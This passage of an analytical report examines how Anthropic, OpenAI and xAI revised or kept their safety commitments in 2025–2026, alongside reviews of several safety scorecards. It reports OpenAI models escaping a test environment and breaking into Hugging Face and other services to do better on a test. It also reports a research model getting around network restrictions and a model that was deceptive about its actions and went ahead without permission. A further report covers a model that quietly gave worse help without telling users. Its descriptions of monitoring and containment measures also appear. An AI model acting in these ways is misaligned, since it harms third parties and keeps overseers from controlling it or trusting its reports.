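| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Part of a higher safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
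| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In use | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower of which requires a written case that Anthropic has dealt with the risk of misaligned models | One threshold, at about the level of the old upper one, with no such case required |
| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |
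| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on |

The roadmap's goals aren't binding, but the Risk Reports are a firm commitment. They also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, which GovAI considered a meaningful improvement. METR, an outside organization, reviewed the first report's section on automated research. It published an updated review alongside the original to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

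Anthropic promises to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. If competitors will soon follow, it will still delay if it has strong evidence that all of them can show their own risks are contained, and it needs time to match them. If one rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay development.

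GovAI noticed that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong protections and could weaken them if competitors were lax. Now it starts with weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because it then applies by default. Anthropic's policy states that the company expects this to happen often.

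### The case for the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If the most careful one stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

In its post announcing the new policy, Anthropic wrote that it had hoped crossing a threshold would alert other companies and governments, but its tests had proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results didn't show that they were dangerous. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also wrote that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that a report by RAND, a research organization,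 had described its highest level of protection for model weights, level 5, as "currently not possible".

These are good reasons to doubt that the old policy would have worked as planned, but they don't support every part of the change. The RAND remark is about level 5, while the protection that Anthropic explicitly moved into its recommendations was roughly level 4. For that level, Anthropic has to rely on the weaker argument that meeting the standard alone would be too costly. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused while reckless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". Giving early warning counts in its favor, but it also means that the argument rested on a forecast of how rivals would behave.

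The other argument, from Karnofsky, is that a strict rule gives a company a motive to deny that its models are dangerous. GovAI applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's options. Anthropic could keep the pause commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use its escape clause when a pause was required, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI preferred the third option.

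Anthropic also had options between these. GovAI proposed some promises that required little sacrifice and that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of ability. GovAI also thought that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

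### Whether it broke a promise

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches blog post, argued more sharply that Anthropic had replaced a line that could have prevented a release with one that would only document it. The post accepted the company's reasoning about competitors and said this was more troubling than a lie would have been, because the promise had lasted only until it became a disadvantage.

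In its defense, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and nobody has shown that it skipped a required step in doing so. But the executive summary of version 2.2 described the document as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Readers could reasonably expect that ordinary competition would not be enough reason to drop that commitment.

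The escape clause is the better defense. According to GovAI, the 2023 version was very narrow. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

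OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* similarly allowed the company to relax a safeguard because of a competitor, but it set more conditions. OpenAI first had to confirm that the competitor had released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It also had to announce the change, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

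Anthropic's clause made its promise to pause conditional, as a careful reader of the 2024 text would have known. The clause is a weaker defense against people who joined or supported the company because of the 2023 text, which would have released Anthropic from the promise only in an emergency. Anthropic also didn't use the clause in February 2026. It would have had to show that a competitor had passed the threshold without adequate protections, and it avoided this by rewriting the policy.

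GovAI's verdict was mixed. Its researchers reacted badly at first, mainly because they thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting high risk but justifying going ahead wouldn't get the same reaction. They became more positive after studying the new reports and roadmap. They had never thought a pause likely, and they concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't follow. But they agreed that Anthropic had let people believe the commitment was binding, and they worried that other companies would loosen their own commitments without adopting the new reporting.

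That seems about right. Anthropic gave up a promise it probably wouldn't have kept and took on some duties it can keep. People who had relied on the promise still lost something, and the new duties don't make up for that loss.

### The day Mythos Preview entered internal use

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, the day version 3.0 took effect. Two weeks earlier, the company had published a note about the lower of its two old research thresholds, which a model would reach if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed the threshold.

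Anthropic's leaders probably knew the old rule might apply soon, because they had said that their best model was hard to clear and had a stronger one almost ready.

Anthropic did not necessarily rewrite the policy because of Mythos Preview. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for a year. Anthropic may also have adopted the policy on the day it began using the model internally so that the new rule about models in internal use would apply from the start. It is also unclear whether Mythos Preview would have crossed the old threshold, because in April Anthropic reported on whether the model met the new one, which is considerably higher.

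The effect on safety may have been small. If the model had crossed the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from misaligned models and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its April assessment of Mythos Preview included much of the same material. But the old policy would also have required the case to show that the risk was acceptable, which Anthropic did not have to do after February 24.

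### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised the new policy four times by July. Some changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Other changes are hard to classify as stricter or looser. In May, Anthropic expanded its threshold for novel biological weapons to include attacks about as bad as COVID-19, having previously covered only far worse ones. But a model now met the threshold only if it could replace scarce experts, whereas before it only had to help significantly.

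The research threshold changed most. In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. If better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, the threshold requires an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might fall well short of that.

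Version 3.1 also let Anthropic declare the threshold met if it observed or expected such a doubling, provided automation plausibly explained a substantial part of it. The threshold could also be met if models became able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic then made the first route harder to meet in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. Progress now had to be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as its best extended run without such help. Continued progress also had to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, whereas before the possibility was enough.

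Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each model speeds up work on the next. It didn't want to count cases where AI tools only made up for a slowdown elsewhere and progress stayed steady. This is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but it means Anthropic could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models as of July 15, a week after the change, and METR thought these models might already have crossed the threshold. Anything that meets the July wording also meets the looser April wording, so a crossing was at least as plausible under the old rule. This shows that Anthropic was redefining the threshold when its models were already close to it, though not that it did so to keep them below it.

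### Declaring the threshold met

In August, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures in the private version of the report, leaving little margin. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold in July.

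METR's wider assessment, published on November 5, was based on about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported the main measurement behind this conclusion, which was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index that combines many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even allowing for some exaggeration, this shows how far productivity can differ from progress.

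Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate, the speed-up is 0.9. Without AI's 80% share, the rate would still have risen by 0.18, to 1.18. Actual progress is then 1.9 / 1.18, or roughly 1.6 times what it would have been without AI's added help, which is less than double. But AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so the true ratio could be higher. People can therefore accept METR's figures and still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the same report and thought that it already had.

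Anthropic's statements changed within days. On November 2, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't met it. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, and said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

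The last two statements are consistent, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. There is also good reason to act on expectations, because benchmarks measure finished models, and by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is months old. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. As Zinner observed, Anthropic didn't disclose which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and forecasts for future models were among the things it had kept METR from publishing.

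Version 3.4 didn't require Anthropic to pause at this point. The company had undertaken to do the following:

- complete ambitious research projects on security
- keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, including from its own models
- examine its models' behavior and tendencies systematically
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty program together
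- report on all of this in Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on jailbreaks on October 6, almost three months early. The more demanding measures, such as protecting the weights from the best-equipped states, were recommendations that it hadn't promised to follow alone. Its promise to delay if it was clearly in the lead probably didn't apply either, because OpenAI and Google were so close behind.

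The declaration gives some support to the argument about perverse incentives. Once crossing the threshold no longer implied a pause, Anthropic announced, without waiting for proof, that it had crossed it. But the announcement came five days after METR's assessment, in a securities filing, where Anthropic also had strong reasons not to mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on November 5 to publish the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

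### Tests for a fair revision

A company can comply with almost any policy by changing it first, so critics need a way to tell a fair change from an evasion. Five tests seem useful, though none is decisive alone.

People who relied on a rule should get notice of a change in time to object or alter their plans. Anthropic's policy lets it publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and it announced version 3.0 that way. But it dropped the implied pause more than eight months before it declared the research threshold met, which is far better than dropping it on the day a pause was due. Notice of the change to the 2023 promise was worse, because someone reading the website summary wouldn't have learned of it.

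A company that changes a commitment should give reasons that fit the change and might persuade someone with nothing to gain from it. To its credit, Anthropic has explained all its major revisions. Its explanations are weakest where they cover only part of the change, as with the RAND remark about level 5.

A good reason is less convincing if it was available long before the company acted on it. This weakens the argument about insiders and, to a lesser degree, the collective-action argument. Competition was no surprise in 2026, but Anthropic could fairly point to two years in which tests proved ambiguous and governments did little.

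A revision that only makes the company's life easier deserves more suspicion than one that also adds a burden. The insider rule seems to have relieved Anthropic of a burden without adding one. Version 3.0 removed the largest potential burden but added regular reports, which have already exposed the company to public criticism. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic closed a $30 billion funding round in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion, up from about $4 billion when it made the original promise. Tech Trenches didn't claim that one caused the other, and the timing can't establish that, but the higher valuation does show how much more a pause would have cost by then.

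The most informative test is probably whether the old rule was about to bind, because a company learns how hard a promise is to keep when it has to keep it. The change to the insider rule clearly fails this test, since Anthropic needed to meet the standard within days. Version 3.0 is less clear. The lower research threshold was close, by Anthropic's own account, while the upper one was still some way off. Anthropic has set itself a similar standard for its roadmap, under which it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't reach it. If it had applied that standard to the old security requirements, it would have needed a better reason than their difficulty to change them.

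Outsiders usually can't apply the last test properly, because they don't know which models are in training or how the company rates them. When a company loosens a rule, it could fix this by stating which current and upcoming models the old version might have covered and what that version would have required. It could also keep the old rule in force for any model already in training. Anthropic could then still have narrowed its insider standard in May 2025, but the old standard would have applied to Opus 4.

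## Dangers and precautions that no commitment settled

A company that has promised very little seldom needs to rewrite its promises, and its adherence record can stay nearly clean whatever it releases. Adherence records also give no credit for precautions a company never promised. Between July 2025 and November 2026, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI each faced a danger that their commitments covered poorly or not at all.

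### Grok 4 and the advantage of promising little

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, it could be held to fewer commitments than its rivals. As Nolan (2025) explained in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, xAI had never publicly joined the White House pledge to report on major releases. It had signed the Seoul commitments, but these set no deadline for reporting. xAI's clearest breach was missing the deadline to revise its draft framework, and meeting that deadline wouldn't have revealed what Grok 4 could do.

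xAI published no such report on Grok 4 for more than a month, longer than Google had taken with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the charge against it was weaker because it had given its word less often.

Suppose one company makes ten promises about testing and reporting and keeps eight, while another makes one promise and keeps it. The first has kept 80% of its promises and the second 100%, although the first has done far more. A company that cared about this score would promise less. Critics can create the same incentive by giving more attention to companies that do more. Stein-Perlman remarked, while criticizing the release, that he wrote little about xAI and Meta because they did so little on safety.

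One remedy is to judge every company by normal industry practice, whatever it has signed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did this when he called xAI's lack of reporting "reckless" and a break from best practice. But Marks works for a competitor, and normal practice was fairly loose, since Google and OpenAI had both released models that year before reporting on them.

Another way to judge a release is to ask directly how dangerous the model is. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. If he was right, the most serious accusation was false, and xAI could at least act on what it found. But his reply didn't help outsiders judge the danger. Marks wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly,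 and whether the results called for more safeguards.

xAI gave some of the answers on August 20, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). With the safeguards removed, the version for businesses scored 60% on text questions about practical virology and 47% on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Both scores were above xAI's figures for human experts. The company called biology its area of highest concern and said it had put filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products. With its protections in place, it rated the overall risk as low.

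These scores would have been more useful in July. xAI described the versions on sale in August but didn't say when it had added the filters. If it added them only after the launch, the public could for some weeks use a model with very high biology scores and weaker protection. Anthropic had put filters on Claude Opus 4 in May because it couldn't rule out this kind of danger. For someone who wants a weapon, a well-filtered model is a poor substitute for an unfiltered one, so Grok 4 could have added a good deal of risk even if Opus 4 was just as capable.

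The public record doesn't settle when the filters went on. xAI's adherence record would look the same either way.

### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy also had a gap in April 2026, since none of its capability thresholds concerned hacking. Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available and allowed its partners to use it only for cybersecurity. It wrote in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

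So the company withheld a model that its policy allowed it to release and whose catastrophic risk it had rated as low.

Other organizations have tried to establish how dangerous the model was. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was significantly better than earlier models at simulated attacks with many steps, though models had already been improving quickly. On June 11, 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which compiled the public evidence and separated the ability to find a software flaw from the ability to exploit a known one, since an attacker needs both.

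Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some skeptics had argued that the two models were roughly equal, but Epoch found that several of the early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

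The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Epoch thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

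Epoch's estimate gives a rough idea of how much the restriction could reduce risk. Suppose that an unprotected general release would have added 3 chances in 100,000 of a catastrophe (an invented figure) each month until rivals caught up. If they caught up after seven months, withholding the model for that long would reduce the risk by 21 in 100,000. Across Epoch's range, the reduction would be between 9 and 39 in 100,000. The benefit would be larger if defenders used the time to fix flaws permanently, and smaller if attackers got hold of the model anyway.

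The full restriction lasted about two months. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, the two were the same model, but Fable 5 had classifiers that screened for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. Fable 5 either refused such a request or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user when it did so.

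A precaution that a company never announces can mislead people, just as a broken promise can. Under one of the new precautions, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse help with building advanced AI without telling the user. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called this "shockingly hostile", and Anthropic quickly switched to open refusals and handovers.

### Why a company might do more than it promised

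The simplest explanation for the April restriction is that Anthropic thought a general release would be dangerous. If so, the decision counts in its favor, because its policy did not require the restriction. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause, and some critics had taken that as a sign that it would now release models it should hold back.

Others suspected a sales tactic. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, quoted a skeptic who thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that it was advertising a powerful model nobody else could evaluate. The newsletter The Batch mentioned observers who thought Anthropic was trying to persuade the market that it had the strongest technology, but The Batch itself found it reasonable to restrict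 the full model while security teams caught up.

People who took the danger seriously also disagreed about the size of the jump. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made an alarming video about the model and later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* Zvi argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model fitted the existing trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had still crossed a frightening threshold.

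Epoch's review makes it hard to believe that the danger was only hype. It doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a true claim to have built something dangerously powerful is also good advertising. Anthropic probably gave up some revenue, which counts against that motive, but outsiders don't know how much.

Anthropic's motive for withholding the model makes little difference to the risk, since attackers lacked access either way. It matters more for predicting what the company will do next. A company that withholds models for publicity will presumably stop once doing so no longer attracts attention. Even a sincere precaution is hard to rely on if the company hasn't promised to continue it. Anthropic could have released the unprotected model in May without breaking any commitment it had made about hacking.

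Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to this kind of restriction on principle. He wrote in August that it was not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). By then, OpenAI had already had a serious accident with a model it had not released to anyone.

### The Hugging Face break-in

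On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had reduced their usual refusals to see the most they could do. The models apparently broke in to do better on the test. They also got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it.

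The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a stronger research prototype that the company said it never meant to release. The harm came from testing inside OpenAI that no customer had requested, before any release of the stronger model. OpenAI later said that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If so, a reviewer could have judged the release of GPT-5.6 Sol correctly and still missed this danger.

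Safety frameworks call for this sort of test, and skipping it would have prevented this accident but left the company knowing less about its model. OpenAI needed better containment, and it had some warning of that. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation run.

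OpenAI also acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It said it had concentrated on models its employees were using and on its main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

The break-in fell far short of the "severe harm" that OpenAI's framework concerns, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But the incident is good evidence about misaligned action. It should raise an analyst's estimate of how often models attempt something harmful under pressure to succeed, and of how often they get past the barriers around them. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests.

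### Whether the models had reached "Critical"

OpenAI's framework had two levels for hacking ability, High and Critical, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. Under the 2025 text, a model could reach Critical in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, in many well-defended critical systems, without human intervention.
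- It can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

If a model reached this level, OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards appropriate to that level. The rule applied during development regardless of the company's release plans, so it could cover a research prototype.

Several critics thought the break-in met this description. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical, because they had worked on their own for a weekend and tried different ways in. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said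 OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the break-in didn't cross it.

Johnson conceded that the wording left room for dispute. The flaws the models exploited may not have covered "all severity levels", and OpenAI might require a model to show that it can take deep control of a computer's operating system. One break-in also doesn't prove that a model can break into "many" critical systems.

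These doubts apply only to the first route. The second doesn't mention severity or require many targets, and it fits the incident better. OpenAI had set the models a test, and they found on their own that attacking another company would help. OpenAI also wrote that the incident showed advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", which is close to the wording of its threshold.

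In its defense, OpenAI could still have argued that Hugging Face wasn't a sufficiently hardened target, or that several models had together managed what none could have done alone. The models' low refusal rate would be a weak defense, because the threshold concerns what a model can do.

OpenAI made none of these arguments when Fortune asked about the threshold. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On July 28, the company added that it would take its findings to its safety advisory group and board committee under the framework. On August 7, it repeated that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. On September 1, it said a later model, Astra, was the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it never gave the prototype that rating.

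On the public evidence, the critics' reading is the more natural one, at least for the prototype. That doesn't quite establish a breach, because it is also unclear what the rule required OpenAI to do. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. If "halt further development" referred only to that model, OpenAI did roughly what the rule required, though perhaps too late. If it covered all models of similar ability, OpenAI had to stop much more.

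### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI did slow down over the following months, in several steps.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let some resume |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules |
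| August 18 | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 to October 1 | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November 18 | Published an account of its new safeguards |

OpenAI emphasized in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra played no part in the break-in. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models that OpenAI planned to deploy. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

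Altman presented the pause as keeping an old promise. He wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would take action if it felt its models' abilities were outstripping its safety work. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if people followed the safeguards in its latest report. This reversed their usual roles, since Anthropic had long been the more cautious of the two in public.

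Whether OpenAI kept the specific promise in its framework is debatable. It never halted all development of Astra, because some training and evaluation met the new security rules and continued. The framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate standards, and the company had begun listing stricter controls on August 7, before it formally rated the model Critical. On a stricter reading, a company that can't rule out the highest level of danger should stop until its standards are complete, and OpenAI was still defining and introducing them on August 18. As with Anthropic's rule about internal use, much depended on when the company made its own determination.

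OpenAI also announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company said its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI still gave Astra the Critical rating two weeks later, which makes the timing of the rewrite less suspicious. It estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used, and said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

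OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after the model received a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described stronger protections against harmful hacking. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company gave the model to a limited set of organizations first, with paying customers to follow within days. OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers and acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate defensive work.

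The next pause began on September 20, after a research model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and was too ready to go ahead without permission (quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

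OpenAI's capability thresholds cover what a model can do, so they didn't require the company to withhold a model for dishonesty. Its decision to do so is harder to dismiss as advertising than Anthropic's decision in April, because saying that a product lies about its work is unlikely to attract many customers. But customers also wouldn't want such a product, which suggests an ordinary commercial motive. Altman called the decision "normal course" and said the model wouldn't have been good for users. OpenAI may have been protecting the public, its customers or both.

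By November, OpenAI was conducting frontier training without live internet access and monitoring all internal use of models with tools. It had also built a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone has to give that order first. Under the targets OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. A response within an hour would still be a great improvement on one that took a weekend.

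It isn't clear how much of this OpenAI has promised to continue. OpenAI introduced the rule about internet access with the words "we believe the responsible approach is", and tied it to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. If the company later decided that these had improved enough, it could restore access and argue that it had never promised otherwise.

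## Scorecards and outside assessors

Working out whether OpenAI's pauses satisfied its framework takes hours of reading, and so does settling most disputes of this kind. People who want to compare a dozen companies usually turn to scorecards instead. Some scorecards grade a company's promises, some grade whether it kept them, and a few try to grade the resulting harm or danger. They all produce a percentage or a letter, so a reader can easily mistake a good grade on promises for evidence that the models are safe.

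Three recent scorecards cover most of the large developers. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the companies that signed the White House pledges. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the text of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes a report card called the *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year.

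| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | 16 companies' White House pledges | 12 safety frameworks | 9 companies' safety practices |
| **Method** | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria | 37 indicators in six domains |
| **Evidence** | What the companies had published by the end of 2024 | The text of the frameworks | Public material up to June 3, 2026, and a questionnaire |
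| **Scorers** | The researchers themselves | Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit | Seven outside experts |
| **Result** | Average 53%, range 13% to 83% | Median 18%, range 8% to 34% | C+ at best, three Fs |
| **What the grade reflects** | Compliance, as far as companies documented it | Promises | A mixture of promises, practices and outcomes |

None of the three estimates how much a particular release changed the risk of a catastrophe.

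### The White House pledges

Wang and colleagues made their indicators from phrases in the pledges. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether a company had security practices for its weights, whether it had a program for detecting insider threats, and whether it limited access to staff who needed it. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and the whole team settled the rest. That agreement rate is fairly modest, since two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the pledges' ambiguous wording.

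OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all scored at least 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The Forum, an industry association for AI safety, may deserve some credit, because it publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply. But its members were also large developers with plenty of staff to write documentation. They had all signed in the first round, too, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because Inflection, the only other company in that round, scored 36.7%.

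Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The average for that pledge was 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its results, and the difference matches the effect of a perfect score for Palantir that appears only in the results. Most companies scored zero in either case. Among the other areas that matter for catastrophic risk, companies scored lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero.

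A zero means that the researchers, who ignored leaks and news reports, found no adequate evidence in what the company had published. But only one of the eight pledges required companies to publish anything about their conduct, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights. It could fully keep its pledge to protect them and still score 0% on it. A company could also earn credit without doing much, because the researchers counted constructive steps even when its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

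Some of the pledges also didn't suit the companies that signed them. A company that hardly develops models has few weights to protect. The average score on the watermarking pledge was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio satisfied it automatically.

The total score is a poor measure of catastrophic risk because all 30 indicators count equally, and four of them cover watermarking while three cover red-teaming. Individual indicators are more useful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming across all the dangers the pledge lists, and only five of the sixteen companies had adequately reported their safety evaluations.

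Companies can be generous when they describe their own compliance. Meta said it had fulfilled the pledge to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers thought sharing had to go beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty program without saying whether the program covered its AI systems. The researchers recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on this publicly. Anthropic already had a web page that matched each commitment to what it had done, though such a list doesn't establish that the actions were sufficient.

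### How much the frameworks promise

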